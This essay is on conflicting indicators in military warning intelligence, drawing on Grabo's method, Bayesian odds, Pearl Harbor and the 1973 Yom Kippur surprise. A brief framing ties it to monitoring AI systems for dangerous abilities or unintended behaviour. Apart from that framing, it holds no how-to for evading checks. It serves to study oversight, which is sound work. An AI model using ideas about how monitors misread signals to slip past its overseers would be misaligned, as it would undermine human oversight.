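# Conflicting indicators in military warning intelligence and what they suggest for monitoring AI

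## How warning analysts use indicators and how indicators can disagree

Indications and warning (I&W) is the intelligence practice of watching for preparations for a hostile act and alerting decision-makers in time. Its basic tool is a list of indicators, which are events that analysts specify in advance because they would expect to see them if such an act were being prepared, such as a call-up of reservists, an issue of ammunition to front-line units, or the sudden cancellation of a leader's trip abroad. The United States and its allies developed the practice after the Second World War, mainly to detect a Soviet attack. Its history contains many examples of people trying to interpret conflicting evidence, because before most surprise attacks some indicators suggested war and others suggested peace.

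An AI indicator is a sign, chosen in advance, that an AI system is gaining a dangerous ability or behaving in ways its developers did not intend. One example is a high score on a test of hacking skill. Developers and governments now track many indicators at once. When one worsens while another improves, they have to decide, as the military analysts did, whether to raise the alarm or attribute the bad sign to a harmless cause.

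### Why warning became a separate job

Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from Cynthia Grabo. US Army Intelligence recruited her shortly after Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and she specialised in warning from 1949 until she retired. Her textbook began as a classified handbook in the early 1970s, and a much condensed version, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), was released to the public three decades later. In it, Grabo explains that Pearl Harbor and other wartime attacks had discredited the older idea that wars begin with a declaration or some other conventional notice. Long-range weapons then made an undeclared attack far more dangerous.

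The first indicator lists date from 1948, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter of Sayle's *The Next War*. After the Communist coup in Prague that February, British and American analysts looked for signs that the Red Army was about to seize Berlin. The British passed on a checklist, the Americans seem to have expanded it to 112 indicators, and the British then cut it to 81. North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 turned this informal effort into a formal one. Within weeks, an interagency group soon known as the Watch Committee was meeting every week, according to Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*. In 1954 it acquired a permanent staff, the National Indications Center.

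*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton's article for the CIA's in-house journal, describes how this worked. The Center had 25 staff and a duty officer at all hours. The agencies screened incoming reports from Friday to Monday noon. The staff then compiled an agenda, and each agency held its own "pre-watch" meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee's senior officers reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and drafted their conclusions in the same meeting. A printed report went out on Friday. In a crisis the cycle could be much shorter, and occasionally a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was called to meet. Under one early draft of the rules, the CIA's *Addition to Proposed Draft Terms of Reference Watch Committee of the IAC* (the IAC was the board of agency representatives above the committee), members were to report as opposing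 views any substantive differences they could not readily reconcile. The committee lasted until 1975.

Every agency already employed analysts to follow the news, but Grabo argues that warning needs separate analysts because daily reporting has no room for old, tenuous or contradictory items, which warnings often depend on. New indications may also dry up in the ten days or two weeks before an attack. An analyst who reads only the latest reports can then conclude that the danger is passing when the other side has merely finished its visible preparations.

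### From list to judgement

Analysts first compile a list of indicators. In Grabo's account, they draw on what any army must do before it attacks, what they know of the opponent's doctrine, and what that opponent did in its last real crisis. They learn the most from real crises, because no exercise rehearses everything. American analysts refined their Warsaw Pact lists after watching the Soviet Union prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. The lists grew long, with a dozen or more steps under mobilisation alone. Patton describes plans for a list of things that embassy staff in Moscow might notice during an ordinary day, such as closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places. These signs might help confirm that the city was preparing for an attack.

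Patton defines an indicator as a major action the Soviets *must* take before they are ready for war, while Grabo defines it as a step the adversary *should or may* take. If a step is unavoidable, knowing that it has not happened nearly rules out an imminent attack, but the absence of a step that is only usual proves much less. Patton's colleagues also sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparations to those expected immediately before an attack. Grabo reports that most lists later dropped such distinctions because they could mislead. For example, some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, and one regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition that same week.

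Collection then yields indications, which are actual observations that bear on an indicator. "Call-up of reservists" is an indicator, and a report that a certain depot took in reservists on Tuesday is an indication. Grabo says that field officers rarely consult the indicator list and that, once something ominous begins, they need exact instructions about what to look for in their own area. Headquarters can supply these instructions when part of a pattern appears. When Patton's colleagues learned of one major step, they would ask the field about the others that should accompany it.

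Analysts record the information they receive in a chronology, the tool Grabo rated above every other. They enter each development, alleged plan or rumour that might bear on an attack, with a note on its reliability. They also include their own government's moves, which may have provoked a reaction. They order the entries by when each event happened rather than when the report arrived, and often find that scattered preparations started at about the same time. American specialists, for example, took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. If analysts had ordered entries by date of acceptance, the regiments' arrival would have appeared most of a year away from whatever else Hanoi was doing when it sent them.

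Analysts also use the chronology to record anomalies, which are observations that do not fit what is normal, whatever their cause. Many turn out to be insignificant, but Grabo writes that "all crises are made up of anomalies". What counts as normal can also change. Davis, in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, another article from the CIA's journal, gives the example of the Soviet navy, which kept no year-round surface squadron in the Mediterranean before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 but always had one there afterwards. Davis's rule of thumb was that a single abnormal reading need not be serious, but several at the same time should bring the analyst "closer to the edge of his chair".

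Critics objected that chronologies make unrelated events look connected just because they happened around the same time. Grabo accepts this criticism of analysts who include everything, but replies that once a crisis is over, people nearly always judge more of the information to have been relevant than they did at the time. Her point holds for cases in which a crisis occurred, but it doesn't show how often similar clusters of unusual events came to nothing.

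Once the entries are in order, the analysts should test each one against several hypotheses: it is a preparation for war, it belongs to peacetime, it fits some stage between the two, or it has no bearing on any of these. Grabo found that agencies often neglected this step. Few had time for it in a crisis, and agencies tended to come to joint meetings with settled positions and discuss those instead of the evidence.

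Finally, somebody has to issue a judgement, and Grabo suggests five questions as a start: whether the leadership is committed to its objective, whether force could achieve it, whether the country has the necessary forces or is assembling them, whether the political options have run out, and whether the risk is tolerable. For the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, she answers yes to all five. Answering these questions would not have predicted the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because the risk was extremely high and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had underestimated it. A correct judgement also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. In mid-November 1950, the interagency committee gave what Grabo considers substantial warning that China would intervene in Korea on a large scale. No one ordered a halt to the American and allied advance towards the Chinese border, and the main Chinese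 offensive began on 26 November.

Grabo writes that even a crisis involving a great national mobilisation may include only a relatively small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive indicator list. Even the best collection will observe only some of those actions, and the last preparations before an attack are among the most likely to go unseen. Ticking off items, she writes, has never produced a warning and never will. State Department officials had the same worry when the Watch Committee was new. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* quotes their fear that a set of approved indicators would lead to "mechanical handling".

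### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

A tally fails partly because it gives every item the same weight. How far an indication should move an analyst depends on two quantities. The prior odds are the odds of the feared event before the new observation arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the event is coming than if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

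new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a neighbouring country will attack within a month at 1 in 20, which is odds of 1 to 19. The neighbour then calls up reservists. The analyst estimates that this would happen in 80 per cent of cases before an attack and 10 per cent otherwise, since armies also call up reservists for exercises. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 per cent. The analyst then learns that the army has sent its most experienced conscripts home on schedule. If that would happen in 20 per cent of cases before an attack and 80 per cent otherwise, the likelihood ratio is one quarter, and the odds fall to 2 to 19, a probability of a little under 10 per cent.

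The two indications conflict but don't cancel out, and the analyst ends up about twice as worried as at the start. The ratio for the conscripts has to account for the call-up, because an army that is secretly gathering reservists has a reason to send conscripts home openly.

An analyst's conclusion depends as much on the starting probability as on the evidence. A colleague who started at 1 per cent and accepted every one of these ratios would finish at about 2 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on how much weight each observation deserves and still disagree about whether to issue a warning. A low starting probability is usually justified. Grabo estimates that things are pretty normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an office with no current information could report every day that all was quiet and seldom be wrong.

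Grabo thought calculating a probability was useful because it made people examine the evidence piece by piece. She had little interest in whether the result was 65 or 75 per cent. She cites two attempts to apply Bayes' theorem after the fact. One gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of major Chinese intervention in Korea as of mid-November 1950. The other began at more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in Cuba in mid-September 1962 and reached even odds by the end of the first week of October, a week before the Americans found them. These results are encouraging, but Grabo cautions that such reconstructions can make the method look better than it is, since they cannot recreate the pressure and uncertainty of the time and may leave out the irrelevant reports that analysts had to read. She also repeats an observation that an analyst who is uncomfortable with the resulting odds will go back and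 lower the assessments.

### Four kinds of disagreement

One kind of disagreement is between categories of evidence, as when an army mobilises during a political calm. Grabo expects most analysts to dismiss a partial mobilisation then as an exercise, and she thinks history largely supports them, because very few wars have started without some deterioration in political relations. Political signs can also be alarming when there is no military threat. In 1958 China produced some of its most violent propaganda over Lebanon, where it had no ability to act. Grabo considers a total contradiction between military and political signs rare, though the North Korean attack of 1950 came with hardly any sign of a crisis.

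Disagreement between sources is about whether something happened at all. In 1965, for example, Hanoi's public statements revealed huge call-ups of men, but American specialists who counted only the units they could identify did not confirm the expansion until months or even years later. Grabo compares this situation to a trial in which other witnesses dispute the prosecution's key witness. It is premature to interpret a mobilisation while sources still disagree about whether there is one.

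Positive and negative indications can also conflict. For example, tanks may move up to the border while no reservists report to the depots behind them. A negative indication is definite knowledge that an expected preparation has not happened, which is easy to confuse with having no information. Grabo warns that many entries listed as negative will turn out, on inspection, to be cases where analysts have no information. Headquarters can learn little from a field report that reads "mobilization, negative" until it knows which depots the reporter visited. Some apparent conflicts disappear after this check because the supposed negative indication was only missing information.

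In the remaining kind of disagreement, the indications conflict with the standing estimate, the settled judgement of what the adversary intends. By March 1950 US Army Intelligence was correctly reporting that North Korea had the forces to attack the South at any time, but it also reported that it did not expect an attack for the time being. Agencies still work with standing judgements. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) contrasts the warning mindset, which focuses on possibilities, with the more usual habit of choosing a most likely assessment and maintaining it as an "analytic line".

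This conflict is harder to resolve than the others because the estimate affects what analysts accept as an indication. Grabo quotes Frank Denny, who directed the National Indications Center in the early 1960s, as arguing that nobody will accept any activity as preparation for an attack, even tentatively, as long as the prevailing view is that an attack is inconceivable. In the worked example, the analyst starts with very low odds, which may be reasonable, and then uses the same belief to decide that the call-up must be an exercise, which lowers its likelihood ratio to about 1. The analyst has therefore counted the belief twice, and no number of further call-ups can change it.

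A draft in the CIA's *Duties and Responsibilities of National Indications Center* provided that the Watch Committee's continuous evaluation might require a review of the conclusions in the national estimates. The value of such a review depends on how the reviewers interpret the evidence, and in the summer of 1968 American analysts interpreted the same Soviet troop movements in opposite ways. Grabo recorded soon afterwards that analysts who thought an invasion of Czechoslovakia would be irrational tended to see the movements as more pressure on the government in Prague, while those who thought Moscow would never give up control of the country tended to see preparations to invade.

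## The conflicting evidence before Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed more than 2,400 Americans. The United States then had no indicator lists and no committee that met weekly to compare the agencies' evidence. Its officers still had plenty of evidence that Japan was about to go to war, but most of it concerned places thousands of miles from Hawaii.

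### Where the evidence pointed

American codebreakers solved Japan's main diplomatic cipher, which they called PURPLE, in the summer of 1940, so officials in Washington could read much of what Tokyo told its ambassadors. On 22 November 1941, they read a message giving Japan's negotiators until the 29th to reach an agreement, after which things would happen automatically. But the Japanese army and navy used different codes, as the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains, and the Americans had large gaps in their knowledge of those codes. The diplomatic messages could not reveal the navy's plans because the diplomats did not know them.

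The evidence for an attack on south-east Asia was the most plentiful. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, briefed its commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, every morning, and in 1946 he described these briefings to the Joint Committee, the congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor. Layton's colleagues could not read Japanese naval messages, but they could study who was calling whom, a method called traffic analysis. From the middle of November they noticed ships working for commanders other than their own, which meant that the Japanese were forming task forces. Those commanders were in touch with Formosa (now Taiwan), Hainan and French Indochina. Attachés, consuls and merchant captains saw loaded ships sailing south. Radio traffic had looked similar in February and July 1941, when Japan sent forces south to put pressure on Indochina.

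On 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel what it called a war warning. The department expected an aggressive move within days and named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and possibly Borneo as the likely targets. Layton thought this fitted the picture he already had. He also believed the warning was partly a result of reports that the radio units in Hawaii and the Philippines had sent to Washington shortly before. If he was right, the warning was partly repeating the fleet's own evidence, and confirmed much less than it seemed to.

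Some officers thought Japan was more likely to attack the Soviet Union. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, which gave Japan a chance to attack Siberia while the Red Army was fighting in the west. When the Japanese cabinet fell in mid-October, the Navy Department told Kimmel that war between Japan and the Soviet Union was a strong possibility, and that Japan might also attack the United States and Britain.

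In Hawaii, the Army worried about sabotage. Late in November General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, warned General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that hostile action was possible at any moment, and ordered him to report what he had done. Short answered only that he had alerted his department to prevent sabotage. The New York Review of Books notes that Marshall failed to tell him this was not enough. The Defense Department's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) found that Short assumed he would get advance warning of anything worse. He kept his fighters on four hours' notice and stored his anti-aircraft ammunition some distance from the guns.

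Evidence for an attack on the fleet was thinner. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a report from Peru's minister there that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble came. On 24 September Toyoda (1941), the Japanese foreign minister, asked the consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which warships and carriers lay in each. He also asked it to distinguish ships at anchor from those tied up and, if possible, to mention when two or more lay alongside the same wharf. US Army translators finished this message on 9 October. On 18 November Togo (1941), the next foreign minister, asked for another report on ships in the harbour, and the translation of his message took until 5 December.

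Someone planning to bomb ships at their moorings would want this information, but so might a saboteur. A consulate that already reported on ship movements may also have used a grid to keep its telegrams short, and Toyoda did tell the consul to abbreviate as much as he liked. Kimmel had the most reason to be curious about the grid, but nobody in Washington told him about it, so he could not weigh these explanations.

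Military planners had already considered a raid on Pearl Harbor. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, Navy Secretary James Forrestal noted that Navy plans had anticipated that a war might open with a surprise attack on ships in Pearl Harbor, a submarine attack on ships in the fleet's operating area, or both. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period*, part of a wartime Army investigation, says the joint defence plan for Hawaii ranked air attack as the primary threat. Kimmel told the same board in 1944 that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an air attack.

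Two late indications were about the timing of an attack more than its place. On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six or so. The fleet's daily intelligence summary described this as another step towards large-scale operations, and Kimmel underlined the sentence. On 3 December he learned that Tokyo had ordered its posts in Hong Kong, Singapore, Batavia, Manila, Washington and London to destroy most of their codes and burn their secret papers. Both indications had a high likelihood ratio for war, but for choosing between targets the ratio was close to 1, since Japan would have wanted the codes in Manila destroyed whether or not it also meant to bomb Hawaii.

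The evidence for a southern offensive was correct, and Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor. The raid was meant to stop the American fleet from interfering with that offensive, so evidence of the offensive did not count against a raid. But once officers had found one convincing target, they had little reason to look for a second.

### The missing carriers

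At the start of December, Kimmel asked Layton for a sheet showing where the Japanese navy was. The sheet Layton delivered on the 2nd omitted Carrier Divisions 1 and 2, four large carriers in all, because neither command had appeared in identifiable radio traffic for at least 15 days and possibly 25. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland next to Honolulu, without Layton knowing. Layton said he hoped someone would have sighted them before then. That day's summary recorded that analysts had partly identified over 200 of the new call signs and that none belonged to a carrier. On the 5th, the analysts still had no information about the carriers.

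Layton thought he was not hearing the carriers because they were in home waters. Ships near a Japanese port used low-power radio to reach the shore, and the navy then passed their messages along land lines, which American stations could not intercept. Kimmel later counted seven similar periods of uncertainty in the previous six months. Layton would have suspected deliberate radio silence if headquarters had been sending messages to carriers that never answered. But he saw no messages to them either, so he concluded that they had no part in the operation and were waiting at home, as he believed they had done during the Indochina crisis in July.

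Both parts of this argument were weaker than they looked. Hanyok (2008), a former National Security Agency historian, reports in *Catching the Fox Unaware* that from 5 November Tokyo sent its naval messages to collective call signs and put the names of the real recipients inside the encrypted text. A carrier that received orders every day would then look the same as one that received none. The precedent from July was also doubtful. Hanyok writes that two carriers sailed south towards Taiwan under radio silence that month and that the British found them only because one broke it, although another Japanese account dates the incident to January. Hawaii's traffic summary for 16 July, in a list published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, put the carrier *Hiryu* and probably others near Taiwan, awaiting operations in the south. At least one of the silences that made December's seem normal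 may therefore have happened while carriers were on the move.

The carriers assembled in the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, and left for Hawaii on 26 November with their transmitters disabled. Japanese planners feared that a sudden silence would alert the Americans, so they sent the ships' regular radio operators ashore to transmit from bases in Japan under the old call signs. American listeners recognized these operators by the way they tapped out Morse code. On 22 November the station at Cavite in the Philippines took a bearing on the flagship *Akagi* that ran through the naval base at Sasebo, although the ship was in the Kuriles. Further bearings on 24, 27 and 30 November and 4 December also pointed to Japan.

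Hanyok counts at most a dozen deceptive transmissions that the Americans intercepted. These were enough to mislead American intelligence because they agreed with its standing estimate that the main Japanese force would wait near Japan for the US Navy to cross the Pacific. The force had done so in every fleet exercise that American radio intelligence had listened to since 1927. The estimate was sound until January 1941, when Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, decided to strike first, and American intelligence missed the change.

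Tokyo reached the silent ships by broadcasting each message several times on different frequencies. Analysts in Hawaii noticed the repeats but concluded that the Japanese were trying to disguise how much traffic they were sending. On 30 November the analysts thought they heard *Akagi* talking to merchant ships, and Layton told Kimmel that it was probably arranging to refuel from tankers. Experts also disagreed about where the carriers were. In Washington on 1 December, naval intelligence placed all six in southern Japan, while the head of the Navy's war plans placed three carriers in the islands that Japan governed in the central Pacific.

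Layton and Joseph Rochefort, who ran the radio intelligence unit in Hawaii, insisted after the war that the Japanese could not have fooled their stations. Hanyok rejects this because their pre-war reports contain no doubts about any intercept or bearing. Those reports are better evidence on this point than the later recollections.

The likelihood ratio helps to show how much the silence should have counted. Suppose that carriers dropped out of the traffic in a third of ordinary weeks and were certain to do so on a raid. The ratio would then be 3, which would raise a 1 per cent chance of a raid to about 3 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the false bearings, which pushed the analysts' estimate back down. But even a 3 per cent chance of losing the fleet might have justified some precautions. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell,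 2016) later modelled the case and also concluded that the silence was informative.

More radio intelligence would not have been a good test of the home-waters explanation. A second station could have crossed its bearing with Cavite's to locate the transmitter thought to be *Akagi*'s, but that transmitter really was in Japan. The Americans needed somebody to see the ships, or to see that they had gone, but Japan kept foreign attachés and journalists away from its naval bases and held up ships that came too close. The Americans could also have searched the sea around Hawaii. *Time* reported that the Navy's 69 patrol planes were few, but enough for some long-distance reconnaissance. They flew only to the south and west, however, and the carriers came from the north, having learned the patrol directions from Japanese radio intelligence.

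### The submarine and the radar plot

The first warning on the morning of the attack came from the minesweeper *Condor*, whose crew thought they saw a submarine near the harbour entrance at about 3:50 and signalled the destroyer *Ward* by flashing light. The *Ward*'s captain, William Outerbridge, gave his account in testimony published as the Hewitt Inquiry's *Submarine Contacts Outside Pearl Harbor, December 7th, 1941*. He understood that the submarine was heading west and searched there for about an hour. He then asked *Condor* for details and learned that the submarine had apparently been heading for the harbour entrance, so he had been searching in the wrong direction.

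Outerbridge did not report the contact to headquarters. *Condor* had not reported it either, and he took this as a sign that its captain did not really believe he had seen a submarine. He thought it could have been a buoy. If Outerbridge had asked for the submarine's course at the start, the *Ward* would have gone to the right place, and asking *Condor*'s captain how sure he was would have settled whether he doubted the sighting.

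According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack* (1941), the officer on watch called Outerbridge to the bridge at 6:37. The helmsman had seen what again looked like a buoy, but it was moving. Outerbridge judged that it was following a supply ship towards the harbour at about 12 knots. It did not look like any American submarine, and he had orders to attack any unescorted submarine in that area. He opened fire, saw a shell hit the conning tower and dropped depth charges.

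In his first message, he said only that he had dropped depth charges on a submarine. He then worried that whoever read it might think he had attacked a whale or a blackfish, so at 6:53 he sent another saying that he had also fired on it. People fire guns at things they can see, so he meant the second message to rule out that explanation before anyone at headquarters could suggest it.

The *Ward*'s report did not reach the watch officer at the naval base until 7:12, and he told his chief of staff, according to the official findings in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. The anti-torpedo net across the harbour mouth had been opened at 4:58 to let minesweepers in, and it stayed open until 8:40. Headquarters had reason to be wary of submarine reports. In the ten days after the attack, the *Ward* recorded 18 contacts, but its crew never saw another submarine. Still, a gun hit on a surfaced conning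 tower was stronger evidence than an echo, and asking the *Ward* one question would have shown which of the two this was.

Even confirmation of a hostile submarine would not have proved that aircraft were coming. Outerbridge did not expect them, and when he heard explosions an hour later, he supposed that workmen were blasting a new road. But the confirmation should have made officers think of the Navy's own plans, in which a submarine attack and an attack on the harbour might come together.

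The Army detected the third anomaly at 7:02, when two privates at the Opana radar station, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, saw a large blip on their screen. According to DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana, Pearl Harbor, Hawaii*, from the National Archives, Lockard reported the blip to the Army's information centre. A group of American B-17 bombers was due from San Francisco that day, and he was told to forget about it.

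This was a reasonable guess, since an officer expecting friendly aircraft should expect to see them on radar. Bombers from California and bombers from a carrier would both have appeared as approaching aircraft, but the officer might have been able to tell them apart by their number. Elliott's plot, now at the Center for Legislative Archives, indicated a large number of aircraft. The officer could have asked how many there seemed to be and compared the answer with the number of B-17s due. He could also have compared their course with the bombers' expected route. Neither check required new equipment or secret information.

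The submarine and radar reports reached different services within ten minutes of each other. An officer who had both would have found the B-17 explanation harder to accept, because it did not explain why a foreign submarine was trying to enter the harbour. The services had co-operated poorly for some time. Kimmel had not told Short that the carriers were missing, and according to the official findings, the responsible commanders did not discuss the meaning of the warnings they received in the ten days before the attack.

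Even if the radar contact had been correctly identified at 7:02, the warning would have come less than an hour before the first bombs, and Short's fighters needed four hours to get ready. The gunners might have fetched their ammunition and the ships' crews gone to their stations, which could have saved many lives but would not have prevented the attack.

### Signals and noise

The best-known account of this evidence is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, called information that points to the coming event a signal, and irrelevant or misleading information noise. She argued that American officers had many signals, but that these were hard to recognise because the noise supported other reasonable hypotheses, such as a Japanese advance southwards or an attack on Siberia. The signals were also scattered between agencies, and secrecy kept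 some from people who could have used them.

Wohlstetter's argument is partly about hindsight. An investigator who already knows where the bombs fell can pick out the harbour grid and the missing carriers from the files and ignore the rest. In a passage that the History News Network quotes, she writes that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Before it, the officers had to work out which items belonged together while other items supported what she calls "all the wrong interpretations". If Japan had attacked only the Philippines, investigators would have found equally persuasive evidence in the troop convoys, the war warning and the burning of codes in Manila, and they would have treated the Pearl Harbor grid as routine spying.

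Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article the CIA released in 1993, describes an American professor with no access to secrets who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend. He added that the attack would almost certainly include a diversionary naval raid on Hawaii. The same weekend, well-known officials, journalists and experts at a meeting in the Midwest generally agreed that the United States was unlikely to be drawn into a Pacific war. The professor's forecast is impressive, but anybody who collects predictions after a disaster is likely to find a good one, and Kimmel would have needed a way to recognise before the attack that this one was correct.

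Northridge instead attributes the failure to a false American stereotype of the Japanese as poor pilots and imitators who could not seriously hurt the United States, even though foreign observers in China had seen how capable their forces were. This prejudice may well have made a raid seem less likely. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the officers in Hawaii had ranked air attack as the main danger, and Layton's mistake about the carriers came from detailed knowledge of how the Japanese navy had behaved for years.

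Wohlstetter expected the evidence before the next attack to be ambiguous too. She concluded that governments should decide in advance how to respond to ambiguous signals, including false ones, rather than simply tell analysts to look harder. The responses must be useful if the attack is real, tolerable if it is not, and repeatable without exhausting the government's forces or starting a war. In Hawaii, such a plan might have required the navy to search to the north whenever it lost track of the Japanese carriers, or to close the harbor net whenever a ship attacked a submarine, without first agreeing on what the Japanese intended.

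### Whether the decisive information was ever collected

In *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor* (1991), David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disputes that the signals were there. He argues that no intercept ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and that the Americans failed to collect the information they needed. To foresee the raid, they would have needed spies in Japanese naval circles, regular reconnaissance of the Japanese fleet or far more codebreakers, and they would have had to start years earlier.

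The state of American codebreaking supports him. Hanyok reports that by December 1941 translators had recovered the meanings of about a tenth of the groups in the Japanese navy's main code, mostly digits and stock phrases. He compares this to reading a foreign text with a dictionary that defines a random tenth of the words. The Department of Defense's *A New View of Pearl Harbor* says the codebreaking effort had only two officers and ten civilians in 1935, most of them clerks. In it, Frederick Parker argues that the naval messages the Americans intercepted but could not read might have allowed analysts to predict the attack. Translators worked through many of these messages in 1945 and 1946 and found substantial detail about the planning of the raid.

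Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987) makes a similar case by comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway six months later. It argues that what Wohlstetter called signals were mostly too vague to count as signals, and that the Americans used good information well when they got it. By the spring of 1942, Rochefort's team could read parts of the Japanese naval code. They worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway, Kimmel's successor acted on their conclusion, and American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* reaches much the same view from a wider set of cases, but adds that commanders must also be willing to listen.

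By the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the Americans had better information than before Pearl Harbor, but they were also already at war with Japan. Commanders therefore considered a Japanese attack on an American base much more likely and could act on weaker evidence. Midway shows that good information can prevent a surprise, but comparing it with Pearl Harbor cannot show how much of the difference in outcome was due to the information.

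Layton told the Joint Committee that he had asked the Pacific Fleet's analysts to review 72 major American carrier raids during the war in which surprise was possible. The Japanese were already at war and looking out for such raids, yet 21 achieved complete surprise and 32 partial surprise. Only 15 achieved none, and the analysts could not classify the other four. Layton had an obvious interest in showing that surprise was hard to prevent, although he said he had told the analysts to be cautious. If the figures are roughly right, expecting an attack often does not prevent surprise unless the defender also knows where the carriers are, which favours Kahn and Levite.

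The two views imply different benefits from handling the conflicting evidence better. If Wohlstetter is right, officers who compared all their evidence and kept several hypotheses open would have had a somewhat better chance, and prepared responses would have helped even when they guessed wrong. If Kahn and Levite are right, the same officers would have acknowledged more of what they didn't know, but they still would have had no idea that six carriers were approaching from the north. On their view, the money and effort should have gone into codebreaking and reconnaissance.

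Kahn and Levite have the stronger case for the weeks before the attack. The Americans had no direct evidence of where the carriers were going, and the little evidence they had of the carriers' position was planted. Kahn and Levite's case is weaker for the harbour grid, which the Americans had translated two months before the attack and kept from Kimmel. It is weaker still for the last hours, when a destroyer hit a submarine and a radar crew detected the attacking aircraft.

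Handling the conflicting evidence better would also have affected what intelligence the Americans collected. Layton's estimate of the carriers' position depended almost entirely on radio, and he had told Kimmel that he did not know where four of them were. If they had treated this as an open question, they would have had a reason to send patrol planes north. The belief that some carriers were in the Marshall Islands, far to the south-west, persisted after the attack. When the Japanese fleet broke radio silence on the day of the attack, the Americans could not tell from direction finding whether it was north or south of Oahu, and Layton recalled that Kimmel sent his search planes south.

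## How signs of attack were explained away in October 1973

At about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Egypt attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and Syria attacked those on the Golan Heights. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and most of Israel's soldiers were reservists who were at home or in synagogue. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the 19 days of fighting. Unlike the Americans before Pearl Harbor, who had lost track of the ships that were about to attack them, the Israelis could see both armies and had a source close to the Egyptian president. But they also had an explanation for nearly everything they saw, and most of the explanations were plausible.

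### The Concept

Israel kept one division in the Sinai desert, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967, and Egypt would attack with five. The division was supposed to hold the Suez Canal until reservists arrived from the centre of the country, about 250 kilometres away. A general call-up took workers out of the whole economy, so the government wanted to order one only when it had to, and it relied on Military Intelligence, the army's intelligence branch, to tell it when one was needed. Military Intelligence was the only body in Israel that produced intelligence estimates. Its director, Major-General Eli Zeira, had assured the army that he could give enough warning of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up.

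The assumption behind his department's estimates became known as the Concept. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, said it had two parts. Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and in particular to hit the main airfields and paralyse the Israeli air force. Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

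*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) traces the first part to the Egyptians themselves. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser, was spying for Israel and supplied documents and accounts of top-level Egyptian government discussions. These showed that the new president, Anwar Sadat, wanted a weapon that could reach Israeli cities, so that Israel would hesitate to bomb Egyptian ones. The Soviet Union was in no hurry to sell him aircraft with that range, and the Israelis didn't expect them to arrive before 1974 or 1975.

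The Concept was therefore a reasonable reading of good intelligence, and events seemed to confirm it. Egypt did not attack at the end of 1971, and the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, attributed this to fear of a military failure. In November 1972 Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, reported that Sadat had ordered the army to open fire at the end of December. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Zeira told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero". Within weeks Israel learned that Sadat had backed away from the plan. Another alarm, in May 1973, also passed without a war.

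These episodes seem to have given Zeira some basis for his confidence in the Concept. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader who was not waiting for new weapons would have gone to war in one such scare out of three. A scare that ended quietly would then be 1.5 times as probable if the Concept was true as if it was false, and three in a row would multiply the odds in its favour by about 3.4.

The calculation wrongly assumes that Sadat's reasoning never changed. During 1972 he decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he already had. His army would cross the canal, hold a strip of Sinai protected by anti-aircraft missiles, and leave the rest to diplomacy. The head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, later claimed to have passed on information about this new strategy, but Zeira denied it. Either way, Military Intelligence kept basing its assessments on the old strategy. American intelligence had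 made the same kind of mistake about the Japanese fleet in 1941.

Some of the evidence for a change was available in December 1972. Sadat had just replaced his minister of war and was moving large quantities of advanced equipment to the canal zone. Several Israeli ministers warned against relying too much on logical analysis of what Egypt would do, and Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might".

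### The build-up and the reasons given for it

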